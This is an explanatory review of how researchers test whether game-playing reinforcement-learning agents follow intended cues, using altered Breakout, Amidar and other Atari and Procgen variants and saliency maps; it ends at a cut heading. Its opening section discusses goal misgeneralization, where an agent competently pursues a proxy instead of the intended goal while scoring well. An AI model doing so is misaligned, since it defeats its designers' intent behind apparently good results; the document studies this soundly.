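# Modified game variants as tests of whether reinforcement learning agents use intended cues

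## How an agent can score well while following the wrong cue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, and in game-playing agents it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that it collects more reward over time. In the notation of Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, a policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

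J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here R is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no term for which part of the screen the policy responds to, so two policies that earn the same rewards at the same steps score equally, even if they follow different cues.

The designers of a game expect a competent player to act on a certain feature of it, the intended cue. During training, another feature, a proxy cue, may accompany the intended cue so closely that a policy can use the proxy instead and score just as well. Such a policy is called a shortcut. In Pong, an agent can follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and in the platform game CoinRun, it can head for the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin. To find out which cue a trained agent uses, researchers alter the game and watch what the agent does in the new version,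 called a variant.

Most of these experiments use one of two collections of games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) provides an interface to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent receives the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games in which an algorithm generates the levels, so researchers can train agents on some levels and test them on others.

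Four training methods recur. DQN, from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), estimates the future reward of each action from raw pixels and picks the action with the highest estimate. A3C, from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), runs several learners in parallel and trains the policy directly, alongside an estimate of how good each state is. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive for large policy changes in a single update. *IMPALA* (2018) spreads an A3C-type agent across many parallel workers. These general methods produce specialized networks. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a DQN network trained on one game could not play another well.

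### Why the training score cannot reveal the cue

Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, a target appears at the left or right edge of the screen with equal probability, and the player earns a point by moving towards it. A lamp also lights up on one side, and it is on the same side as the target in 98 of the 100 rounds. A policy that follows the target scores 100, while one that follows the lamp scores 98. The gap is the number of rounds times the probability that the lamp and target are on different sides, so it approaches zero as the two cues agree more often.

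A loss of two points in a hundred would go unnoticed because scores can vary far more than that between training runs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 2,312 for PPO agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man, with a spread of 465 across three training runs, about a fifth of the score. Only the rounds in which the lamp and the target disagree show which cue the agent follows, and the score combines them with all the other rounds.

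Training may sometimes find those two extra points eventually, but an agent can also learn a proxy instead. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons: the proxy may depend on features that the network learns more easily, and it may bring feedback more often than the real goal does. How closely the proxy must correlate with the real goal is an empirical question. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents learning when to call a tool relied more on a superficial cue in the prompt as the correlation between cue and task increased, and that this reliance largely disappeared below about 80%. Those agents are very different from an Atari network, so the figure at most suggests that such a threshold can exist.

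Running the agent again in its training game does not reveal that it follows the wrong cue either, although researchers usually evaluate Atari agents this way. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, grant that this is reasonable if the agent will only ever play that one game. Claims about what the agent has learned need a different test. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels, roughly as in Atari training, and then put the levels in random order. Agents that had looked competent over the first several levels had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

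The usual remedy is a zero-shot test, in which the agent plays a variant it never saw in training, with no further learning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a field of its own that aims to produce policies that cope with new situations. The tests described here use the same procedure more narrowly, to separate x from z and see which one the agent follows.

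### Removal, relocation and decoupling

There are three ways to alter a cue, and the catalogue in HackAtari's *Modifications*, a list of ready-made Atari variants, has examples of each.

Some variants remove the cue. In Kangaroo, one setting disables the monkeys and another disables the falling coconuts. An agent that needed the missing object should play worse without it, but an agent that didn't need it might also play worse simply because the screen has changed.

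Some variants relocate the cue. A Fishing Derby variant swaps the fish between the two players' sides, and a Space Invaders variant shifts the protective shields by a single pixel. The key observation is whether the agent goes to the object's new position or its old one.

Decoupling breaks the correlation between two cues while both stay visible. HackAtari does this in Pong by randomly perturbing the opponent's movement. Each object still looks as it did in training, and only the combination is new. Decoupling can overlap with relocation. For example, moving a coin away from the end of a level also decouples it from the wall it used to stand beside.

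### Four ways to build a variant

Atari's source code is not public, so the HackAtari team edits the console's memory while the game runs. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, and earlier work had established which bytes describe which objects. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Bytes 33 to 43 govern the cars' movement, and writing the same number into each makes the cars drive in line. Some properties are stored in two bytes, one of which the game overwrites at the next step, so editing that one has no effect. This method also cannot change anything the game does not keep in memory, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo.

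Rewriting the game removes that limit. Foley and colleagues reimplemented Atari games in the programming language Rust, so that researchers can export a game's state at any moment, change it and resume play from there. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, did the same for more than 45 games in JAX, a library for fast computation on graphics processors, and their version lets researchers move Kangaroo's ladders. A rewritten game differs slightly from the original, however, and small differences in timing or random numbers are enough to disrupt a trained network. The JAXtari team therefore does not expect agents trained in the emulator to carry over, and researchers train new agents inside the rewritten game instead. The team reports that these agents learn at a comparable pace and find the same shortcuts, for example in Kangaroo.

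Researchers can create a modified variant of a Procgen game by changing only the level generator, which already sets each level's layout and object positions. Langosco and colleagues kept the rewarded object in one place during training and let it appear anywhere in the test. Training on many layouts makes an agent less likely to fail just because a level looks new, but Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on familiar and unfamiliar levels.

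The last method changes only the pixels the agent receives. HackAtari can replace any colour in any Atari game this way. Because the rules, positions and scoring stay the same, a colour change is a useful control, but it cannot make an object behave differently. Editing pixels is also slow, and the HackAtari team recommends it for testing agents, not for training them.

### Rival explanations of a drop in score

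Researchers commonly report the result of a zero-shot test as a performance change,

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

where S is the agent's score, R is the score of random play, and the subscripts mark the modified and the original game. Zero means that the agent does as well as before. A value of −1 means that it does no better than random play on the variant. A negative value has at least four possible causes, and reliance on a proxy cue is only one of them.

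Generic brittleness is the one that researchers most easily confuse with it. Add to the lamp game a policy that moves correctly whenever lamp and target agree on the usual background, and moves at random on any other screen. If the lamp-following policy also moves at random when there is no lamp, the expected scores are these:

| Policy | Training game | Lamp removed | Lamp on a random side | Lamp always opposite | Background recoloured |
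|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the target | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Follows the lamp | 98 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 98 |
| Breaks on unfamiliar screens | 99 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 50 |

Removing the lamp exposes both faulty policies but doesn't distinguish between them, whereas two other columns do. When the lamp is always on the wrong side, the lamp-follower scores 0, a performance change of about −2. A policy has to track the lamp competently to be wrong every time, so confusion can't explain this result. Recolouring the background, which leaves both cues intact, hurts only the brittle policy. The evidence that an agent uses a proxy cue is therefore that it fails in the direction expected from following that cue and plays steadily under unrelated changes. Langosco and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent that fails to do anything sensible in a new setting from one that competently pursues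 the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. Distinguishing these cases often requires a record of what the agent did, since the score may be equally low in both.

In the 2024 HackAtari experiments, PPO agents averaged 31.4 points in Freeway but only 20.4 when all cars drove in line at the same speed, a drop of about 35%. Their scores also fell by 22% when the cars were all one colour but moved as usual. Much of the 35% drop could therefore come from unfamiliarity with the modified game rather than reliance on the usual traffic pattern. This inference fails if the networks had been using colour to tell the cars apart, because the recoloured game would then not be a neutral control.

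A variant may also simply be harder, in which case a player who follows the right cue loses points too. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They use simplifications instead and check with human players that the variants really are simpler. Another check is to train fresh agents on the variant. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents from the original game fell from 2,312 points to 456 in a different maze, while agents trained with that maze reached 2,228, so the new maze was not much harder to learn. The two checks can disagree. In a Boxing variant that disables one arm, the original agents fell from 90.9 to 1.9 and retrained ones reached 82.2, but the human average also dropped, from 0.6 to −12.8, in a study with as few as three players per game. Retraining shows that the same kind of network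 can master the variant, but not that a good player of the original should manage without practice, because the best way to play may have changed. The JAXtari team warns that some modifications do change it.

Finally, a variant may remove the source of an agent's points. In Kangaroo, a player can earn points by punching enemies, collecting fruit and reaching the baby kangaroo at the top of the level. When the HackAtari team removed the monkeys and coconuts, the PPO agents' score fell from 1,838 to 0. Agents trained on the variant from the start also scored 0, as did random play. In Donkey Kong, removing the barrels lowered the score from 3,480 to 0, and agents trained on the variant again scored 0. Points were still available, since human players scored far more than before by walking safely to the end of the level, but no agent had found them. The performance change for the Kangaroo agents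 is −1, the same as for an agent that follows a lamp when the lamp is removed. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by checking whether agents trained on the variant also score 0 and which events earned points in the original game.

### What an interpretable policy adds

HackAtari lists well over a hundred edits, and an agent's score does not show which ones to try. An interpretable policy, one that people can read, helps testers choose. A decision tree over named objects might contain the rule "if the lamp is on the left, move left". From this rule, testers know which object to alter and which mistake to expect, and they need both to tell a proxy cue from brittleness. A saliency map, an image marking the regions that most affect the network's output, is less specific. It could highlight both the lamp and the target, and as Delfosse and colleagues point out in the HackAtari paper, it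 does not explain how the network uses what it highlights.

But how readable a tree is depends on the features it uses. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) fitted a tree to a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man. The tree's top rule checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Feature 12 is one of 16 numbers that a network computes from the screen, not an object that a tester could remove from the maze.

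If the tree itself plays the game, reading it reveals the policy, but often the tree is a copy that researchers distil from a network. Qian, Guo and Zhao let the trained network play 1,000 episodes, record every state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit a tree to those pairs. They then measure fidelity, the agreement between tree and network. They count it as an advantage that the data cover the states the agent actually encounters, but this is a drawback for identifying the cue, because the cues coincide in those states. In the lamp game, a tree that reads only the lamp would match a network that follows only the target in 98% of rounds. If lamp and target always coincided, the tree would match in every round, and no fitting procedure could tell from the data which one the network follows. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) appropriately says only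 that the agent "may" have used the rules in a distilled tree.

A distilled tree can suggest hypotheses about the network, but testing them requires running the network on the variant. If the tree's decisions depend on the lamp, the experiment is to light the lamp on the wrong side and see which way the network moves.

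## Breakout variants and what they showed about brittle agents

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up into a wall of bricks. Hitting a brick removes it and earns points, and the player loses any ball that gets past the paddle. The intended cue for moving the paddle is therefore the ball, although a good player also looks at the bricks to decide where to aim. Researchers have altered the game in many ways to test trained networks, usually without a particular proxy cue in mind.

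### Schema Networks against A3C

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues built a simplified Breakout with several variants. In Offset Paddle, the paddle sits a few pixels higher than in training. Middle Wall puts an obstacle in the middle of the screen that the player has to aim around. Random Target has a single group of bricks that vanishes when the ball hits it and reappears somewhere else. Juggling has no bricks and three balls, launched so that a perfect player could keep them all in play.

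The team compared A3C with its own system, the Schema Network, which learns small rules of cause and effect. Each rule lists the conditions under which an object will have a certain property, or a reward will arrive, one step later. To choose its actions, the network looks for the earliest reward it could reach and works backwards to the moves that lead there. The team did not test DQN, so these results are not evidence about it.

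A3C trained on 200,000 frames of Standard Breakout, and the Schema Network on 100,000 frames of a smaller version, Mini Breakout. Neither trained on the variants. The table gives the average score per episode, with the spread after the ± sign. Agents lose points for missing a ball, so scores can be negative.

| Agent | Standard Breakout | Offset Paddle | Middle Wall | Random Target | Juggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
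| A3C, image only | not reported | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 6.83 ± 5.02 | −39.35 ± 14.57 |
| A3C, image and objects | not reported | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | −17.52 ± 17.39 |
| Schema Network | 36.33 ± 6.17 | 41.42 ± 6.29 | 35.22 ± 12.23 | 21.38 ± 5.02 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The Schema Network's scores roughly indicate how hard each variant is. It did at least as well with the raised paddle as in Standard Breakout, so that change does not necessarily make the game harder. Its score of −0.11 in Juggling is close to perfect, because that variant has no bricks to earn points from. In Random Target, even the Schema Network scored about 40% lower than in Standard Breakout.

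The team reported scores only for games that an agent had not trained on, so A3C's standard score is missing and nobody can calculate how far its performance fell on the variants. Some of its low scores may simply reflect too little training, since it trained on 200,000 frames and Atari research commonly uses 50 million or 200 million.

The comparison was fairer than it may look. The Schema Network received a list of objects instead of raw pixels, but the second version of A3C received much the same information in 34 extra image layers, four marking shapes and thirty marking parts of the paddle. These layers seem to have helped A3C in Offset Paddle and Juggling, though the scores vary too widely to be sure, and made almost no difference in the other two variants. A3C's averages cover only the best two of its five training runs, while the Schema Network's cover all five. This selection favours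 A3C, so it can't explain why A3C did worse.

A bigger difference is that the Schema Network plans while it plays. When a wall appears in the middle of the screen, the network can work out a new path for the ball, whereas A3C has only the policy it learned without the wall. An agent that followed the ball perfectly but had never learned to aim would also lose points in Middle Wall and Random Target, so these variants test planning at least as much as which cue the agent follows.

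Offset Paddle is the most informative of the four variants because the best strategy hardly changes. Kansky and colleagues conclude that A3C had not learned how its actions control the paddle or how the paddle controls the ball. That may be right, but the score is also consistent with a narrower failure. The paddle never left its row during training, so the network may have been unable to locate it anywhere else. Or it may have followed the ball correctly but sent the paddle to where the ball would have crossed the old row. The paddle could then miss, because a ball on a slanted path reaches a higher paddle sooner and at a different horizontal position.

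Another experiment did start from a hypothesis about a cue, the colour of the bricks. The team trained the Schema Network and A3C on a version in which six colours of brick earned a point and two cost one, with the bad bricks in random positions. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. An agent that had learned what the colours meant should aim for the good side. The Schema Network averaged 5.77 ± 4.30, A3C with object information 1.55 ± 6.41, and A3C with the image alone −3.80 ± 7.55. The researchers take A3C's scores near zero to mean that it preferred neither side. That is equally consistent with an agent that ignores colour and one that distinguishes the colours but can't aim.

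### DQN and the invisible wall

The DQN evidence comes instead from the game modes that Atari's designers put on the original cartridges. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, point out that these modes are free of experimenters' bias, since the designers made them to entertain people and not to test software. Mode 12 of Breakout, a removal in the terms used here, makes the bricks invisible. They flash briefly when the ball hits them and then disappear as usual.

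The team trained five DQN agents for 50 million frames on the standard game, where they averaged 72.5 points, and then ran them without further training in mode 12, which makes the wall invisible. Their average fell by about 40%, to 43.4. Agents trained in mode 12 from the start averaged 67.6, though with a large spread of 32.4 between runs. Mode 12 was therefore not much harder to learn, and most of the drop came from switching modes after training.

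But it is unclear what the switch disrupted. The bricks are not a proxy cue, because a competent player uses them too. A player can also score without seeing them, since anyone who keeps returning the ball will break bricks by accident. DQN's score of 43.4 points shows that it could still return the ball some of the time, but not whether it scored less because it could no longer aim or because the empty screen upset its handling of the ball.

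The researchers suspected overfitting, meaning that the network had adapted too closely to its training game. They retrained DQN with two standard remedies: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large weights. After the same amount of training, these agents scored only 34.1 in the standard game and 31.0 in mode 12, a drop of about 9%, compared with 40% for the ordinary agents. They played worse in the standard game but depended less on the exact screen, which the mode 12 scores alone would not show.

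Stronger evidence of overfitting came from Freeway. Farebrother and colleagues saved the network every 500,000 frames during training and ran each copy in the other modes. In the modes with more and faster traffic, the scores first rose and then fell as training on the standard game continued. The agent had learned something useful for those modes and later lost it. The other games did not show this pattern as clearly, so overfitting is only a possible explanation for Breakout.

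The agents that had started with the two remedies reached 96.1 after another 50 million frames, this time in mode 12. Agents that spent all 100 million frames in mode 12 reached only 55.2. A network that does badly on a variant at first can thus still contain much that is useful for learning it.

### Twenty-four versions of one game

In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) trained separate agents on each of the 24 versions of Breakout on the game's cartridge. The versions combine two paddle widths, three sets of rules and four ways of playing, including one with the invisible wall. The agents used Rainbow-IQN, a stronger descendant of DQN, and trained for 200 million steps. The researchers kept the best three for each version. The table compares agents trained on the standard game with agents trained on the variant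 itself.

| Version | Agents from the standard game | Agents trained on this version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 264.6 | 264.6 |
| Player can steer the ball in flight | 212.4 | 420.1 |
| Player can catch the ball | 201.4 | 298.6 |
| Ball passes through bricks | 316.5 | 386.3 |
| Paddle a quarter narrower | 86.1 | 155.8 |
| Invisible wall | 22.0 | 247.0 |
| Narrower paddle and invisible wall | 15.2 | 166.3 |

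The size of a failure depends on what the agents are compared with. When the player can steer the ball, the standard agents score only half as much as the specialists, but just 20% below their own usual score. They trail the specialists because they never learned to steer the ball, which was impossible in their training game, not because their play broke down.

Making the wall invisible cut Rainbow-IQN's score from 264.6 to 22.0, below that of DQN, a much weaker player that had fallen only from 72.5 to 43.4. A policy that kept returning the ball would have earned far more than 22 points, so the Rainbow-IQN agents must have been missing balls they would normally have hit. Either the unfamiliar screen disrupted the network generally, or the network had been using the wall to judge where the ball would come down. Only the second explanation concerns a specific cue, and neither study tested it.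 Rainbow-IQN's longer training may also have made it more specialized, as in the Freeway curves, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle that.

Rusu and colleagues also ran the agents from each version on all the others and arranged the results in a transfer matrix, with one column for each training version and one row for each test version. For many test versions, training on the standard game did not produce the highest score, but agents trained on the other versions did worse on average than the standard agent. Scores in the matrix varied widely, and a statistical analysis of the standard agents' scores found that the effect of one change depends on which others are present. For instance, the narrower paddle lowered the standard agents' scores by about two thirds when the wall was visible but by only a third when it was not. A drop measured on one variant therefore may not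 be the same in a game with several changes.

Such scores can easily mislead, as the timed versions of Breakout show. In one of them, the standard agents scored 116.9, while agents trained on that version for 200 million steps scored 71.9. The gap is weak evidence of transfer because the 71.9 benchmark is unreliable. Fresh agents trained on the same version for only 10 million steps, a twentieth as long, averaged 82.4.

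### Requirements written before the test

Foley and colleagues first stated what an agent that had learned Breakout should be able to do, then constructed game states in their rewritten version to check it. They tested two strong PPO agents. One trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points out of a possible 864, and the other trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777. In each test the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play, and the team ran every condition 30 times.

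The first requirement was that the agent should quickly remove any brick that stood alone, as a player must at the end of a level. The team tested every brick position. Some bricks took a median of about 20 steps to clear and others about 400. The times showed no obvious pattern, though the researchers had expected them to be roughly the same on the left and right. The agent with more training cleared more of the bricks quickly, but its slowest cases were no faster. Neither agent seemed good at aiming for a last brick. The team suggested that the slow bricks may rarely have been the last ones left during training, that the agent may have memorized a sequence of actions, or that it may have learned only to keep the ball in play.

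The second requirement was that the agent should return the ball whatever its starting direction. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) describe the test in a later paper from the same group, also called *TOYBOX*. They launched the ball at five-degree intervals, giving 72 directions, including some the agent may never have met in training. The agents coped well, although their scores varied a lot. For every direction except horizontal, the more experienced agent cleared the whole level at least once in 30 attempts. No player could score from a horizontal launch, because the ball bounces between the side walls forever. When the ball was launched vertically, the agent sometimes kept hitting it with the exact centre of the paddle, so it went straight up and down and the game made no progress.

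A memorized sequence of moves could not have returned balls from so many directions, so memorization is unlikely to explain the slow bricks. An agent that follows the ball competently but does not choose where to send it would fit both results. The launch test is also one of the few Breakout experiments that support the intended cue, because the agent moved its paddle to meet the ball when the team changed the ball's path.

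The third requirement was that an agent should quickly finish an almost complete tunnel through the wall, wherever the tunnel was. Neither agent did this. Both sent the ball to their usual places, the less experienced one towards the right and the other up the centre.

### The same game in different colours

The most recent of these experiments changed only colours. As part of their HackAtari study, Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent on Breakout: DQN, three later modifications of it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. They made all the bricks red in one variant and the paddle and ball red in another. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

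| Agent | Original game | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 (85–178) | 144 (91–215) | 4 (2–6) |
| C51 | 41 (27–64) | 23 (12–37) | 2 (1–3) |
| M-DQN | 284 (202–349) | 261 (176–331) | 15 (11–19) |
| i-DQN | 259 (219–295) | 103 (63–173) | 8 (7–10) |
| PPO | 391 (366–409) | 413 (396–424) | 4 (3–6) |
| IMPALA | 303 (245–350) | 247 (175–322) | 76 (59–121) |

Red bricks made a clear difference only to i-DQN, which lost 60% of its score. For every other agent, the intervals for the two games overlap, so the apparent gains of DQN and PPO may be chance. A red paddle and ball ruined almost every agent's play. Even IMPALA, which held up best, lost three quarters of its points.

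These networks do not receive colours in the first place. Following common practice, the team's preprocessing for PPO turns each frame into shades of grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four frames so that the network can detect movement. A standard formula for the grey value of a pixel is

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

where R, G and B are its red, green and blue values, from 0 to 255. Pure red becomes a fairly dark 76, and pure green a much lighter 150. A change of colour reaches the network as a change of brightness, and its size depends on the exact shades. Two colours that look very different to a person can have the same grey value, in which case the network's input would not change at all. When all the bricks are red, the rows lose their separate shades of grey, but the wall keeps its shape. The ball is only a few pixels wide to begin with, and after shrinking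 it covers a pixel or two, so a change in its brightness can make it much fainter or much stronger against the background.

The two variants work as controls for each other. PPO kept its score when the whole wall changed, so not every unfamiliar screen makes it fail. It failed when the paddle and ball changed, so its play depends on how at least one of them looks. Recolouring each separately would show which one matters, because this variant changes both at once.

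The agents' failure in Breakout when the paddle and ball are red shows that these networks recognize objects much more narrowly than people do. That is a real weakness, but it does not show that the agents rely on shortcuts, as Blüml and colleagues take it to. The ball is the intended cue, and an agent that followed it faithfully but recognized it by its brightness would fail in the same way. An agent that had found a substitute for the ball might even have done better.

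### From a sensitivity to a cue

Most of the Breakout variants show which part of the game the agent's play depends on, but they rarely show which cue it uses. The researchers changed something, measured the score and looked for an explanation afterwards, when several could fit the result. The agent may rely on a proxy cue, it may be brittle to changes in general, or it may follow the ball in the original game but fail to recognize it in the variant.

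Predictions about the agent's movements would narrow down these explanations. In Offset Paddle, an agent that follows the ball but heads for the point where it would have crossed the paddle's old row should move too far in the ball's horizontal direction of travel. If the ball falls at 45 degrees and the paddle has been raised by five pixels, the error should be about five pixels. An agent that can't locate the raised paddle should miss without any such pattern. Telling the two apart would require a record of the paddle's position at each miss. Similarly, in the invisible wall variant, an agent that uses the bricks to judge the ball's return should miss more often after the ball bounces off the wall than after it bounces off the sides.

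## Changing the game state to test claims read from saliency maps

Few of the Breakout experiments started from a suspected cue, but a saliency map can suggest one. If the map is bright over an object, the agent probably responds to that object in some way. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined what researchers had concluded from such maps and tested three conclusions of this kind by editing the game.

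### How a saliency map is made

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists three ways to compute a saliency map. Researchers can alter parts of the image and measure the effect on the output, calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel (the gradient), or use a network with an attention mechanism that weights parts of the image.

The first way is the easiest to follow. In the version that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, a program blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the network on the result and compares the output with the original. It repeats this across the screen at intervals of five pixels. The saliency of the patch centred on pixel (i, j) is

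S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

where zₐ is the network's preference for action a on the original frame and z′ₐ its preference on the blurred one. A final step turns the preferences into probabilities.

Suppose the only actions are left and right, with preferences of 2 and 0, so the agent moves left 88% of the time. If blurring an object changes the preferences to 0 and 2, the agent moves right 88% of the time, and S is 4. If blurring changes them to 4 and 2, S is again 4, but the agent still moves left 88% of the time, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the preferences. So the map doesn't show which action the object favoured, or even whether the object affected the choice. Blurring an object also doesn't show what the agent would do if the object were somewhere else.

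A saliency map can still locate a cue. Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert player in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and added pixels at the top of the screen that indicated the expert's most likely move. Control networks saw random values in the same pixels. The team could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed that only the networks with useful hints focused on those pixels.

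The researchers knew the right answer in that experiment because they had planted the cue, but ordinary games require more interpretation. In Breakout, they noticed that one part of the wall suddenly became salient and stayed so until the ball broke through. They concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode".

### Forty-six claims, three with further evidence

Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers in a set of 90. Every claim depended on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the salient region, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

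Annasamy and Sycara made two of the three claims and altered the game much as the researchers in the previous section did. Their maps suggested that an agent in Ms. Pac-Man had memorized positions, so they added a pellet next to a path it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third claim concerned Seaquest, where the player's submarine must surface for oxygen. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their agent had not learned this, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation.

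Other claims were hard to test. One was that an agent playing Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Their survey covers a small, early literature, so the 7% figure is not an estimate of current practice.

### From a map to a claim that can fail

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which results in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

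The next step is to edit the game so that the concept in the claim stays the same but its surroundings change. The team did this in Toybox, a set of Atari games rewritten by Foley and colleagues. If the agent recognizes tunnels in general, a tunnel in a new place should be about as salient as the old one. The team measured this by averaging the saliency in a box around the object before and after the edit.

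The edit has to be the right kind. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes, all of which change the pixels:

| Class of intervention | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | unchanged | unchanged | Blurring the ball in a frame of Breakout |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | unchanged | Mirroring the Breakout wall together with its tunnel |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed by accident | Teleporting the player in Amidar to test its response to one enemy |

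Saliency methods mostly work by distorting the image. A half-blurred ball never appears in the game, so a network's response to one may reveal little about how it normally plays. A "fat-hand" intervention changes too many things at once to isolate a cause. For example, teleporting the player changes its distance to every enemy and the paths open to it.

How an edit is classified depends on the claim being tested. Shifting the Breakout wall sideways keeps the tunnel but changes its position relative to the ball. The shift is therefore a fair test of whether the agent recognizes tunnels, but a poor test of whether it reacts to tunnels directly above the ball.

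### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

For all three case studies, the team trained agents with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and made saliency maps in three ways: by blurring, by computing gradients and by masking whole objects.

In Breakout, they shifted the wall sideways by various distances. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained this. They therefore also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return, either then or when they mirrored the whole scene.

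The mirror image is the cleanest of these edits because it preserves every distance between ball, paddle and tunnel. Its result counts against the claim that the agent treats all tunnels alike, but is consistent with the narrower claim that the agent aims at tunnels only where it usually digs them. The PPO agents in the Toybox tests also behaved consistently with the narrower claim, sending the ball to their usual places wherever the tunnel was. The maps alone can't confirm this claim because they don't show where the agent would send the ball.

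### Rewriting the score in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, even though playing well doesn't require reading it. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats a route sees the same score at the same point each time, and the score could therefore indicate how far along the route it is. The team claimed that the agent uses the score as a guide to traverse the board and so follows similar paths in each game.

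They tested it by changing the displayed score in four ways, running each manipulation 50 times and studying the first 1,000 steps. For each one, they calculated how strongly changes in reward correlated with changes in the score's saliency, compared with the unaltered game:

| Displayed score | Correlation, object-masking maps | Correlation, blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
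| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the manipulation. The saliency of the score, however, stayed close to its usual course. The paper's text describes all but one of the correlations for the object-masking maps as insignificant, but its table gives p-values well below 0.001 for three of the four. The relationship is weak in any case, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

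Behaviour can change while the map stays the same because the map measures how strongly the network responds to the score, whereas the agent's moves depend on which score it sees. For example, an agent might turn left when the score is 40 and right when it is 60. Its preferences for left and right are 2 and 0 at a score of 40, 0 and 2 at 60, and 1 and 1 when the score is hidden. By the formula above, the saliency of the score is 1 in both cases. If researchers display 60 where the agent normally sees 40, it turns right instead of left, perhaps into an enemy, but the score is equally bright on the map.

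The experiment therefore undermines the map as an explanation of behaviour, but it doesn't refute the claim about the score. If anything, it supports part of that claim, since changing the displayed number was enough to change how the agent played. A score might also be salient for a more legitimate reason. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that it is a good indicator of the current state's value, which DQN estimates together with the value of each action. That can't be the whole explanation in Amidar, because a trained A2C agent doesn't use its estimate of the state's value to choose moves.

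It is less certain that the agent uses the score to guide its route. The random numbers from 1 to 200 were probably familiar from training but appeared at the wrong time, so this manipulation is a decoupling. But sudden jumps in the score were unfamiliar, so brittleness could explain some of the drop in performance. A better test would show the score from another point on the route and check whether the agent makes the moves it normally makes at that point.

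### Moving the enemies in Amidar

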